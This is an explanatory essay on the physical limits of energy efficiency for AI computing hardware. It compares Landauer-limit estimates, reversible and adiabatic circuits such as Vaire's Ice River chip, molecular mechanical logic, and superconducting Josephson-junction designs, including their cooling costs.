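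Counting only inputs and outputs treats the whole operation as a single physical process. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, use this "all-at-once" cost as a lower bound and point out that resetting the intermediate registers costs more. The bound therefore depends heavily on what counts as one step. A training run on ten trillion word fragments takes in at most about 17 bits per fragment. If the entire run were one step, it would need to release only about half a microjoule of heat. With 10 erasures for every operation, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 4 kilowatt-hours. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, the same run needs about 14 million kilowatt-hours.

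Real chips do arithmetic with many separate logic gates, and each gate overwrites its old output when the next calculation arrives. The 4-bit multiplier in Ho and colleagues' paper has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (circuits that add three bits) and 4 half adders (circuits that add two). A full adder usually contains five gates and a half adder two, so the multiplier has 64 gates. At one erasure per gate, it erases about 64 bits per multiplication, while Forethought's method would give four or five at this precision. The same design for 8-bit whole numbers needs 320 gates.

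Floating-point formats make the erasures harder to count. A common 8-bit format has only four significant bits, so the 4-bit multiplier is large enough, but the chip must also add the exponents and then add the product to a running total, usually at higher precision. Lemieux and Overton note that in narrow formats addition now takes more resources than multiplication. An estimate of 500 erasures is therefore plausible for a complete operation, though high for the multiplier alone.

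Separate gates also waste energy that a single process could save. Suppose two gates each erase one bit, and the two bits always match. The bits together hold only one bit of information, but gates that work independently release the heat of erasing two. *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (2018) describes such losses as unavoidable in circuits made of separate gates.

The layout of the gates also affects how much heat a circuit wastes. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) compares two ways of checking whether n bits are all 1. A branching tree of AND gates needs only about log n steps, but its wasted heat grows in proportion to n. A single chain of gates takes about n steps, but its wasted heat stays roughly constant as n grows. With a thousand inputs, the tree needs ten steps and the chain needs 999, so getting the answer quickly takes more energy.

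### The cost of reliable switching

Random thermal motion can flip a bit. If an energy barrier of height E separates 0 from 1, the chance of a flip is about e^(−E/kT), so keeping the error probability down to p requires a barrier of kT ln(1/p). A simple switch loses that energy as heat each time it operates, as *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* explains, and only a carefully timed sequence of steps can reduce the loss to kT ln 2. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) puts the practical minimum at about twice kT ln(1/p).

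Chips switch gates so often that keeping errors rare takes a high energy barrier. At 500 gates per operation, a Blackwell Ultra running at its peak rate would switch gates 7.5 × 10^18 times a second. It would make an error about every twelve minutes with a barrier of 50 kT, and about every six months with 60 kT. Published figures for ordinary logic are somewhat higher. Kish (2016), in *Comments on "sub-KBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate"*, gives 70 to 100 kT, and Mamaluy and colleagues use about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules. Today's transistors use roughly a hundred times that, so even a perfect switch would reduce switching energy only about a hundredfold.

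AI might not need such reliable switches. Neural networks tolerate small errors, and an error rate of one in a million would require only about 14 kT. But accepting more errors can reduce the energy only so far. *Beyond Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relations* (2021) calculates that abrupt switching requires at least 2.8 kT per bit of information, however unreliable the switch.

Physicists disagree about whether the laws of physics require the reliability margin. *Fundamental energy limits in the physics of small-scale binary switches* (2014) argues that the margin comes from how people operate switches, and that a better procedure could avoid it. The bead experiment supports this view. The barrier protecting the bit was more than 8 kT high, yet the average heat approached 0.7 kT because the researchers lowered the barrier before they pushed the bead. But each push lasted at least several seconds,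 while a transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes most of the excess heat in CMOS to draining the capacitors that hold the bit. It also finds that DRAM, a computer's usual main memory, releases the least energy and makes the fewest errors when it works slowly.

### Which assumptions separate the estimates

The table applies the gigawatt comparison to several combinations of these assumptions. The gains are relative to 10^13 FLOP per joule, and wires are included only in the row that mentions them.

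| Assumption | Switches or erasures per operation | Heat for each | FLOP/s on one gigawatt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 10 | 0.69 kT | 3 × 10^28 | 3 million |
| Every gate in a 4-bit multiplier at the Landauer limit | 64 | 0.69 kT | 5 × 10^27 | 500,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, transistors only | 300 | 42 kT | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1,900 |
| Complete operation, moderate reliability | 500 | 50 kT | 10^25 | 1,000 |
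| Ho and colleagues, transistors and wires | 300 | 42 kT, plus wires | 4.7 × 10^24 | 470 |
| Heavy overhead, high reliability | 3,000 | 100 kT | 8 × 10^23 | 80 |

Forethought's figure is higher than the thousandfold gain because it assumes fewer erasures, by a factor of 50, and less heat from each, by a factor of 72. In Ho and colleagues' model, the wires reduce the thousandfold gain by another factor of four. For chips that switch quickly and discard their intermediate results, a gain of a few hundred is the best supported, though it could be wrong by a factor of ten. The millionfold gain would need arithmetic units that act almost as single physical processes and erase bits slowly. Each slow device also does less work, so a gigawatt data centre would need far more of them. Forethought places the millionfold gain outside the current paradigm, so it is compatible with the smaller estimate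 but shouldn't count as room for ordinary chips to improve.

Some claims of large gains also start from a less efficient baseline. Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times better than the 10 to 100 picojoules they estimate for present systems. The peak 4-bit rate of a Blackwell Ultra works out to about 93 femtojoules per FLOP, already just inside that target, though real workloads would use more energy per operation.

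### Comparison with the brain

People often cite the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, as proof that computing could be far more efficient. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain does. His estimates ranged mostly from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Forethought's figure of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning corresponds to running at 10^15 FLOP/s for about thirty years.

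At the central estimate, the brain achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, five times the peak efficiency of the newest chips at 4-bit precision. A gigawatt would run 50 million brains, with a combined 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, chips are twenty times as efficient as the brain. At the high end, the brain is 500 times as efficient as chips and about level with the limit that Ho and colleagues calculate. Comparing the brain with chips' peak rates somewhat understates its relative efficiency, because its 20 watts also cover memory, communication and keeping the cells alive.

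Carlsmith estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's tasks, but neurons do not perform floating-point operations. An apparent advantage for the brain could therefore come from a better method of learning or perceiving, which software might copy on existing chips. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, argues that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for reliable signals, given its layout. If so, the brain is a poor guide to how much further a machine could go. The brain shows that physics permits a very capable mind on 20 watts, but better hardware could be more efficient, and nothing about the brain suggests that fast digital chips can get near the Landauer limit.

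## Reversible computing

Reversible computing keeps enough information to undo every step, which avoids the heat of erasing bits. The Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, then no longer applies to each step, and no known law sets a minimum heat for a reversible operation. But a reversible machine has to run slowly to waste little energy, so it needs more hardware to do the same work in the same time.

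### Gates that keep their inputs

The Toffoli gate avoids the AND gate's loss of information by having as many outputs as inputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1.

| Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

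Each set of outputs from a Toffoli gate comes from only one set of inputs, so the inputs can be worked out from the outputs, and a second Toffoli gate restores them. When the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the other two inputs. When the third input is 1, the third output is the opposite of AND, called NAND, which is enough on its own to build any logic circuit. The Fredkin gate, which swaps its second and third bits only if the first is 1, is also reversible and can also be used to build any logic circuit.

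Each AND made this way uses up a fresh 0 and leaves its two inputs in memory. A long calculation therefore fills the memory with leftover bits, and erasing them would produce the heat that the gates had avoided. According to *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020), Landauer thought this made useful reversible computing untenable.

### Computing, copying and running backwards

Charles Bennett of IBM found a way round the problem in 1973. The machine first runs the program forwards and keeps a record of every step. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing. Finally it runs the program backwards, which undoes the record step by step and leaves only the input and the copied answer.

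This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the record grows with the length of the calculation. Bennett showed in 1989 that a machine can save memory by taking more time. The machine divides a program into segments and stores a checkpoint after each. It computes the first checkpoint, uses it to compute the second, then runs the first segment backwards to clear the first checkpoint. Advancing two segments therefore takes three runs. If the machine repeats this over longer and longer stretches, each doubling of the program's length triples the number of runs but adds only one checkpoint. A program of 1,024 segments then needs only 11 checkpoints at a time, but it takes 59,049 segment runs, about 58 times as many as on an ordinary computer.

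AI arithmetic should need much less of this. A chip that runs a neural network mostly multiplies a stored weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. If it keeps the weight and the input, it can recover the old total by subtracting the product. With whole numbers, the addition therefore erases nothing, and the chip only has to clear the working bits inside the multiplier by running it backwards. *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* (Hänninen, Lu and colleagues, 2013) simulates a multiplier that works this way, with a power supply that switches on one layer of gates after another, then switches them off in reverse order. Floating-point formats are less convenient, because rounding loses information.

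### Moving charge slowly

Reversible gates alone would save almost no energy in a normal chip, which wastes far more charging and discharging its wires than the Landauer limit requires. The savings come from combining them with adiabatic circuits, which move charge gradually and recover most of its energy.

When an ordinary circuit connects a capacitance C to a fixed voltage V, it turns ½CV² into heat, however good the conductor is. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage steadily over a time t. If t is much longer than RC, where R is the circuit's resistance, the current I is about CV/t. The heat produced, I²Rt, is then about (RC/t)CV², or 2RC/t times the ordinary loss. If RC is 10 picoseconds and t is 1 nanosecond, the adiabatic circuit loses about 2% as much energy as the ordinary one. Doubling t halves the loss.

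Discharging works the same way in reverse, which is why the logic must be reversible. To drain a wire gradually, the circuit must connect it to a supply that starts at the wire's voltage, so another part of the circuit must still record whether the wire is a 0 or a 1. Without that information, the circuit can only connect the wire to a fixed voltage and lose the energy.

Reversible circuits still lose some energy at any useful speed. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2023) calls the idea that they use none a common misunderstanding that people often use to dismiss the whole field.

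### More devices on the same power

The longer the ramp, the fewer operations each device performs. Suppose that a device running at clock rate f loses energy a·f in each operation, where a depends on its design. It performs f operations a second, so it uses power a·f². For N devices on a total power P:

P = N·a·f², so f = √(P/(N·a))

Total throughput = N·f = √(NP/a)

A hundred times as many devices, each running at a tenth of the speed, would lose a tenth as much energy per operation. Together they would perform ten times as many operations per second on the same total power.

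| Devices | Speed of each | Loss per operation | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 100 |
| 10^12 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In logic that erases its results, each operation loses a fixed energy E, so throughput is P/E and extra devices add nothing once all the available power is in use. Ordinary chips can save some energy by running slowly at a lower voltage, but only down to the voltage limits described earlier. Reversible logic, by contrast, can use more hardware in place of more power, but a millionfold gain on one gigawatt would need a trillion times as many devices, unless engineers also reduced a.

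The trade-off is better for someone who wants the same throughput on less power. Earley, in the online publication FirstPrinciples, gives the example of a chip that runs at half the clock speed and uses a quarter of the power. Two of these chips together do the same work as the original on half the power.

### How the rate grows with the size of the machine

Hannah Earley wrote *Engines of Parsimony* at the University of Cambridge, before she co-founded the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing in 2021. In it, she analyzes how fast a machine can compute if it fills a region of space and must release its heat through the surface. The power it can use, P, grows with the surface area A, while the number of devices, N, grows with the volume V. A reversible machine's rate, √(NP/a), is therefore proportional to √(AV). An irreversible machine's rate is limited by how fast it can release heat,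 so it is proportional to A.

If the radius grows tenfold, the irreversible machine computes a hundred times as fast and the reversible one 316 times as fast. The reversible machine's advantage grows only as the square root of the radius, but it keeps growing until gravity becomes important at astronomical sizes.

A machine that lost no energy would compute even faster, at a rate proportional to its volume. Fredkin and Toffoli described one in which perfectly elastic balls collide on a frictionless table and their paths carry out the logic. Bennett calculated that the shifting gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would scramble the paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the errors would discard information, which releases heat.

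Earley derives the same √(AV) limit for quantum systems, for slow heavy particles that lose energy to drag, and for molecules that react at random. The molecular case shows how a machine can operate below the Landauer limit despite thermal noise. If 50.5% of reactions go forwards and 49.5% go backwards, the computation advances a net one step per hundred reactions and releases 0.02 kT per net step, about a thirty-fifth of the Landauer limit.

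These results confirm a scaling law that the engineer Michael Frank had found earlier, and show that no design can beat it. They apply less to data centres, which are not solid blocks of circuitry and usually run short of grid power long before they run out of surface area. In a data centre, the number of devices and their design matter more than the shape of the machine.

### Frank's case and the circuits built so far

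Frank has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, first at MIT, then at Sandia National Laboratories and now at Vaire. He argues briefly in *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) that physics limits the efficiency of ordinary computing and that reversible computing offers a way past that limit. The limit is real, but today's best chips are still a few hundred times less efficient than the limit Ho and colleagues calculate, so reversible circuits have to compete with ordinary chips that are still improving.

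Saed Younis and Tom Knight showed in 1993 that a fully adiabatic circuit with memory could be built from standard transistors. Frank's later design, S2LAL, needs eight ramps per clock period, a third as many as the static design it replaces. Sandia News reports that Sandia also designed and fabricated a test chip. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* cites two older circuits. One used about a tenth of the normal energy in simulation, and the other used about a fifth when its designers measured it.

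The most important recent measurement comes from Ice River, a test chip that Vaire made with an older 22-nanometre process. The chip combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. The resonator supplies the voltage ramps and takes the energy back afterwards. Frank told Science News (*This experimental computer chip reuses energy*) that no physical chip had combined reversible logic and a resonator before, and that neither saves a meaningful amount of energy without the other.

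Vaire expresses the result as a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. An ordinary circuit has a factor of 1. According to Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, the share of energy recovered is 1 minus the reciprocal of the factor.

| Result | Basis | Factor | Energy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice River adder | Measured | 1.41 | 29% |
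| Ice River capacitor array | Measured | 1.77 | 44% |
| Ice River before manufacture | Simulated | 2 | 50% |
| Vaire's long-term goal | Company projection | about 4,000 | 99.975% |

The measured factors come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which gives the chip's data rate as 500 megahertz. The adder's 29% matches the figure of about 30% that Science News reports from an August 2025 test. Kahn (2025) had reported in *Fortune* that May that Vaire expected to halve the electricity used by many computations, a claim nobody had independently verified. The chip saved less than half on both circuits.

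A 1.41-fold gain equals about one year of ordinary progress in chip efficiency, and even that may overstate the benefit. The test compared the resonator with a conventional driver, and Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised. A good conventional adder might therefore have used less energy than the one in the comparison. The measurement also excludes the energy an AI chip uses to access memory. Even so, it shows that a complete circuit can recover more energy than its resonator wastes, which is the hard part to demonstrate. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

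The larger numbers are all projections. Vaire wants an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as silicon, according to eeNews Europe, and FirstPrinciples reports that it plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Fanatical Futurist (2025) puts the 4,000-fold gain at probably 10 to 15 years away. In the gigawatt comparison, that gain would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP/s. But if ordinary chips improved by 40% a year, they would be 29 to 156 times as efficient after those 10 to 15 years, reducing the lead over them to between 26- and 140-fold. In April 2026, Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. In September, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) said that further demonstrators had to follow.

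### Leakage, clocks and the price of slow chips

Transistors leak current for longer during a slow operation. If each device leaks power L, the loss per operation at frequency f becomes a·f + L/f, so below a certain speed, slowing down wastes more energy than it saves. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) expresses this as a limit on the share of energy recovered, 1 − c√(τr/τe), where c is a constant, τr is the time the circuit takes to settle and τe is the time leakage takes to spoil its state. If c is near 1, losing only a thousandth of the energy requires τe to be at least a million times τr.

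Suppose a reversible version of the H100 from the last section also used 700 watts at full speed. With the 520 watts of leakage typical of some older transistors, slowing it down would gain almost nothing. With the hundredth of a watt possible in FinFETs, the chip would be most efficient at about 1/265 of full speed, where it would perform about 130 times as many operations per joule. A larger gain would require even less leakage or a lower a. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* lists higher threshold voltages, thicker insulation, purer materials and lower temperatures as remedies for leakage. Reversible superconducting circuits, which a later section covers, largely avoid leakage.

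The power supply is harder to fix. It has to deliver precisely timed ramps across the whole chip. If it loses 5% of the circulating energy in each cycle, the recovery factor cannot exceed 20, however good the logic is. Ordinary chips use amplifiers to strengthen a fading clock signal, but these would waste the energy that the circuit is meant to recover. Ice River uses passive wiring instead, which distorts the ramps over long distances. Its designers also had to do much of the layout by hand because nobody makes automated tools for such circuits.

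Vaire concedes that its chips need slightly more silicon and have a lower top speed, but says they run cool enough to be stacked in many layers, where ordinary chips would overheat. Stacking saves floor space and shortens the wires, but each layer adds to the manufacturing cost. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, likewise told Science News that packing slow chips closely makes up for their low speed but raises the cost.

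Whether slow chips are worth buying depends on how hardware prices compare with electricity prices. NVIDIA's figures for a Rubin site work out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or about $9,000 of electricity over five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the GPU and its share of the site cost $35,000, the total is about $44,000. If reversible chips cost the same and ran at half speed, a buyer would need two of them, and the same work would cost about $74,000 despite the lower electricity bill. A developer who cannot get more power at any price might still pay that. Otherwise, slow operation can bring large gains only if the devices cost far less to make.

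### Mechanical computers made of molecules

Some of the most ambitious proposals would build those devices through molecular manufacturing, the still hypothetical assembly of machines atom by atom. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler designed logic gates from sliding rods a few atoms wide. He calculated that a gate could switch in about a tenth of a nanosecond and lose less than 10^-21 joules, about a third of the Landauer limit. A complete computer would perform about 10^16 instructions per joule. That is roughly a thousand times the number of 4-bit operations today's chips perform per joule, though an instruction and a 4-bit operation are different units.

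Merkle, Freitas, Hogg and colleagues proposed a simpler design in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018). Rigid links turn on joints, and the position of one link determines whether another can move. Mechanical memory usually needs something like a clutch to connect and disconnect parts, but this design uses only links and joints for both logic and memory. Their simulations suggest that a molecular version would be far more efficient than electronics.

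The possible gain depends mainly on friction in the joints. In simulations that Hogg and other colleagues published in 2017, the drag on one type of joint, a single chemical bond turning inside a rigid diamond-like housing, was about 2 × 10^-35 kilogram square metres per second. The energy a joint loses is its drag times the square of the angle it turns through, divided by the time the turn takes. If a logic step turns ten joints through one radian each in five nanoseconds, it loses 4 × 10^-26 joules, about 1/70,000 of the Landauer limit. At 500 logic steps per operation, one gigawatt would support 5 × 10^31 FLOP/s, five billion times today's figure for the same power.

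That estimate counts only friction in the joints and leaves out the motors, the memory and any bits the machine eventually erases. It also requires about 2.5 × 10^26 mechanisms to use the full gigawatt, if each one completes a step and resets 100 million times a second. A gigawatt of Rubin GPUs contains about 10^17 transistors. Nobody has built Drexler's computer or a working system of links and joints, and no factory can place atoms precisely enough to make even one molecular version.

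## Superconducting circuits and the room-temperature superconductor

Superconducting circuits, unlike reversible chips, don't have to run slowly to save energy. Their switches work in a few picoseconds and use hundreds of times less energy than transistors. But almost all superconducting circuits must be cooled to about 4 kelvin, and the refrigeration uses enough energy to cancel most of the saving.

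### The Josephson junction as a switch

A Josephson junction is two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier, often about a nanometre of aluminium oxide. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs that share a single quantum wave, and these pairs can cross the barrier without a voltage if the current stays below a critical value, typically 0.05 to 0.1 milliamps. Above that value, the wave on one side slips by a full cycle relative to the other, and the junction emits a short voltage pulse.

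Quantum mechanics fixes the pulse's voltage, added up over time, at h/2e, where h is Planck's constant and e is the electron's charge. This amount, 2.07 × 10^-15 volt-seconds, is the flux quantum, and the magnetic flux in a superconducting loop comes only in multiples of it. Typical pulses are about 1 millivolt and last about 2 picoseconds (Mustafa and Köse, 2026, *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics*). A pulse within a clock period stands for 1, and no pulse stands for 0. The circuit stores a 1 by trapping a flux quantum in a loop, where current circulates without loss until a clock pulse releases the flux quantum.

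Each time a junction switches, it releases heat roughly equal to its critical current times the flux quantum. At 0.05 milliamps, that is about 0.1 attojoules, compared with 30 to 50 attojoules for a transistor. The junctions are also fast. *Superconducting Digital Electronics* (Yoshikawa, 2025) lists a single storage element that ran at 770 gigahertz and a small 8-bit processor that ran at 60 gigahertz.

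The saving is larger still in the wires. Their energy use is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 1-millivolt signal needs about half a million times less energy than a 0.7-volt one. Over a millimetre, that is about 0.2 attojoules instead of 100,000. Such a weak pulse would soon fade and spread out in a fine copper wire, but a superconducting wire carries it across a chip almost unchanged. In *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*, Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, put the saving in communication at 10,000-fold.

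### What the refrigerator costs

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so it is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300. But a refrigerator has to move the heat back up to room temperature, which takes at least (300 − 4)/4, or 74, joules of work for each joule removed. Each joule the circuit uses therefore requires at least 75 joules in total, which cancels the whole gain. The same is true at any operating temperature, so cooling alone cannot reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit.

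Real coolers use several times more energy than an ideal one. The estimates below assume a cooler with a quarter of the ideal efficiency, which would use about 300 joules for each joule of heat it removed. According to Ambature's *Efficient Computing Comparison of Cryogenic Versus Non Cryogenic Computing Systems*, a cold machine breaks even when it is (1 + C)/(1 + N) times as efficient as an ordinary one, where C and N are the joules of cooling that the cold and ordinary machines need per joule of computing. If C is 300 and an ordinary data centre's N is 0.2, better switches and wires must make the cold machine about 250 times as efficient before it saves any energy.

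### Measured switching energies

The simplest family of superconducting logic, rapid single flux quantum (RSFQ), supplies current to its junctions through resistors, which constantly waste power. Yoshikawa puts this waste at about 20 times the switching energy. His 60-gigahertz processor had 11,000 junctions and used 2.5 milliwatts, or 3.8 attojoules per junction per clock cycle.

Later logic families remove the resistors. Reciprocal quantum logic (RQL) uses an alternating current for both power and timing. *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* (2019) cites a measurement of 0.626 nanowatts per junction at 6.21 gigahertz, which works out to 0.1 attojoules per cycle.

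The adiabatic quantum flux parametron (AQFP) is a superconducting version of the adiabatic circuits in the last section. A flux quantum sits in the left half of a loop for 0 or the right half for 1. An alternating current gradually changes the circuit's energy curve from one valley to two, and a small input current determines which valley the circuit settles into. Superconducting loops hold their current without loss, so these circuits avoid the leakage that limits slow transistors. *Beyond Moore's technologies* (2017) reports about 0.01 attojoules in tests at 5 gigahertz. *Low-latency adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron circuit integrated with a hybrid serializer/deserializer* (2022) cites an 8-bit adder that released 24 kT per junction, or 0.0014 attojoules.

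| Circuit | Basis | Attojoules per junction per cycle at 4 K | With cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSFQ processor, 60 GHz | Measured | 3.8 | 1,100 |
| RQL, 6.2 GHz | Measured | 0.1 | 30 |
| AQFP, 5 GHz | Measured | 0.01 | 3 |
| AQFP 8-bit adder | Measured | 0.0014 | 0.4 |
| Silicon transistor, per switch | Current designs | none | 30–50 |

With cooling included, RSFQ uses far more energy than silicon, RQL about the same, and AQFP 10 to 100 times less. The best AQFP result is about 100 kT at room temperature, roughly what an ideal conventional switch would need to work reliably. These figures cover only the switches and leave out the larger saving in the wires.

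AQFP could dissipate even less energy. In *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic*, Herr (2025) models gates that copy their inputs to make each gate reversible, then erase the copies gradually. With realistic variation between devices, each erasure would release about seven times the Landauer limit. But Herr estimates that such a chip would do about a thousandth as much computing per unit of area as ordinary flux logic. Existing adiabatic circuits are also slow. MANA, a 4-bit processor that Yoshikawa gives as an example, takes 27 clock cycles to complete one operation.

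*Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) cites an estimate that AQFP could run some algorithms seven orders of magnitude more efficiently than silicon, even after counting the energy used for refrigeration. The efficiency gains measured in individual switches account for at most two of those orders. The rest would have to come from wiring that uses less energy and from algorithms that suit long pipelines, and no large AQFP machine exists to test that.

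### Projections for AI

Kundu and colleagues modelled a machine with 64 superconducting processors and compared it with 64 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. They estimated that it would train language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast and run them 9 to 11 times as fast. Each superconducting processor would perform about 2.45 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, compared with 0.99 for an H100. Based on figures from NVIDIA's site, a Rubin GPU performs about 4 petaFLOPS at the same precision, so conventional chips already exceed the modelled ones in raw arithmetic speed.

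Most of the projected advantage comes from moving data faster, and it depends on the generous assumption that each superconducting processor has 16 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The researchers' baseline link supplies only 0.47 terabytes per second, about a seventh of what an H100 has. In the model, raising the bandwidth from 0.5 to 32 terabytes per second cuts the time for one set of answers from 8.8 seconds to 0.52.

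These figures are speeds, and Kundu and colleagues leave the power breakdown, including cooling, to later work, but their figures allow a rough estimate. A unit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a total has about 8,000 junctions. If each switched once at 0.1 attojoules, the two operations would use 0.8 femtojoules at 4 kelvin, or about 240 femtojoules with cooling. That is 8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, or 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s on one gigawatt, about five times Rubin's 16-bit figure. The estimate would rise if many junctions stayed idle in each cycle and fall once memory and clock power were included.

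The startup Snowcap Compute, which launched in June 2025 with $23 million, is trying to turn this work into a product. Its founders include Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, who helped develop imec's design. According to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025), the company expects about 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips of the time, after accounting for the power used in cooling. That would equal nearly ten years of ordinary progress in chip efficiency, but only two years of growth in training compute. The 25-fold gain is a projection, and the company planned its first basic chip for the end of 2026, with full systems later.

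A different kind of superconducting chip has already run small AI tasks. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory and the company Great Sky used one to classify recorded data from a fusion experiment at a million samples per second. The chip is an analogue neural network with optical links, so we can learn little from it about digital logic. Ordinary chips also run at clock rates more than a thousand times that sampling rate, and the announcement gives no energy comparison.

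### Density, memory and links to the outside

Large superconducting chips are hard to build because the flux quantum is fixed. A loop can store a flux quantum only if its inductance times the critical current exceeds that value, so a designer who lowers the current to save energy needs a larger inductor. Razmkhah, Holmes and Pedram (2026), in *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic*, cite a 32-bit multiplier that covers 550 square millimetres and draws about 85 amps. They propose replacing the inductors with vertical stacks of junctions, which they project would raise density a hundredfold, but they have not yet demonstrated complete devices.

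Imec's process aims for 4 million junctions per square millimetre, compared with about 170 million transistors in a 5-nanometre silicon process. Even Imec's target is far beyond existing superconducting circuits. Holmes (2026) reports in *Large-scale Superconductor Electronics* that the largest superconducting logic circuit so far has nearly a million switching devices, and that large-scale uses need 100 million or more. The largest circuit in his table that uses the fully reversible version of AQFP has 28 devices.

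Researchers also haven't settled on a logic family. Holmes describes the field as still looking for a winning combination. *Magnetic Field-Mediated Superconducting Logic* (2026) argues that the alternating-current clocks in RQL and AQFP drastically limit throughput and scale, and proposes a magnetic switch that doesn't need such a clock. Its developers have demonstrated the switching effect but not yet a complete logic family.

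Memory takes up even more space than logic. Imec's superconducting memory uses eight junctions per bit and holds about 4 megabytes per square centimetre, roughly a hundredth the density of on-chip silicon memory. At that density, the modelled machine's 4.19-gigabyte shared cache would need about 1,000 square centimetres of chip. Its main memory is therefore ordinary DRAM at 77 kelvin, where an ideal refrigerator uses only 2.9 joules for each joule it removes.

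Data then has to cross between the cold logic and the warmer memory. Silicon circuits need signals of hundreds of millivolts, so the logic's pulses must be amplified several hundredfold. Mustafa and Köse describe a stack of 16 junctions that produces about 45 millivolts, which a semiconductor amplifier then raises to the level silicon needs. The stack works at only a few gigahertz.

Cables to room temperature also carry heat in. In a study that Holmes cites, each 10-gigabit coaxial cable adds 31 milliwatts at 4 kelvin. Matching an H100's memory bandwidth would take about 2,700 such cables. They would bring in 83 watts, and removing that heat would take about 25 kilowatts, as much as 35 H100s use. A superconducting AI machine must therefore keep most of its data in its cold section or use a link that carries in much less heat per bit.

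### If a superconductor worked at room temperature

A room-temperature superconductor would remove the need for a refrigerator, and people often imagine that it would transform computing. Those hopes rose sharply in July 2023, when researchers in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts above 100 °C at ordinary pressure. Within weeks, other laboratories traced the apparent drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, and found that pure crystals were insulators. Even if LK-99 had been a superconductor, it would have done less for computers than much of the excitement implied.

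The clearest benefit of a room-temperature superconductor would be in delivering power. A 1,400-watt GPU running at about 0.7 volts draws some 2,000 amps, and at that current every 10 millionths of an ohm in the supply path wastes 40 watts. A superconductor could eliminate this loss if it could carry such large currents. The gain in computing would still be modest. GPUs already use about 40% of a data centre's power, so giving them all of it would raise computing output only 2.5-fold, and better conductors could not free most of the other 60%.

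Superconducting wires inside a silicon chip would carry signals faster over long distances, but they would save little switching energy, because the energy lost in switching does not depend on how well the wires conduct. Reversible chips might benefit more, because their resonators lose energy through resistance, although the chips' transistors would still have resistance.

A superconductor alone cannot replace transistors, because computing needs switches. Josephson junctions could provide them, but thermal energy (kT) is 75 times as high at 300 kelvin as at 4 kelvin. Yoshikawa gives a minimum energy barrier of about 100 kT for reliable switching, and present designs release about 1,800 kT of heat per switch. Keeping the same margin at 300 kelvin would raise the heat per switch from 0.1 to 7.5 attojoules. That heat scales with the critical current times the flux quantum, which is a constant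 of nature, so the critical current would have to rise 75-fold. The multiplier that draws 85 amps would then need about 6,400 amps.

At 7.5 attojoules, a room-temperature junction would use less energy than a transistor and about a quarter of the 30 attojoules that a cold junction uses with its cooling. This fourfold gain comes entirely from avoiding the inefficiency of a real refrigerator, since with an ideal one the two junctions would use the same energy. With imec's 8,000-junction unit, arithmetic would reach about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 20 times Rubin's 16-bit figure, not counting any energy saved or lost in memory. The superconducting wires would also keep most of their advantage.

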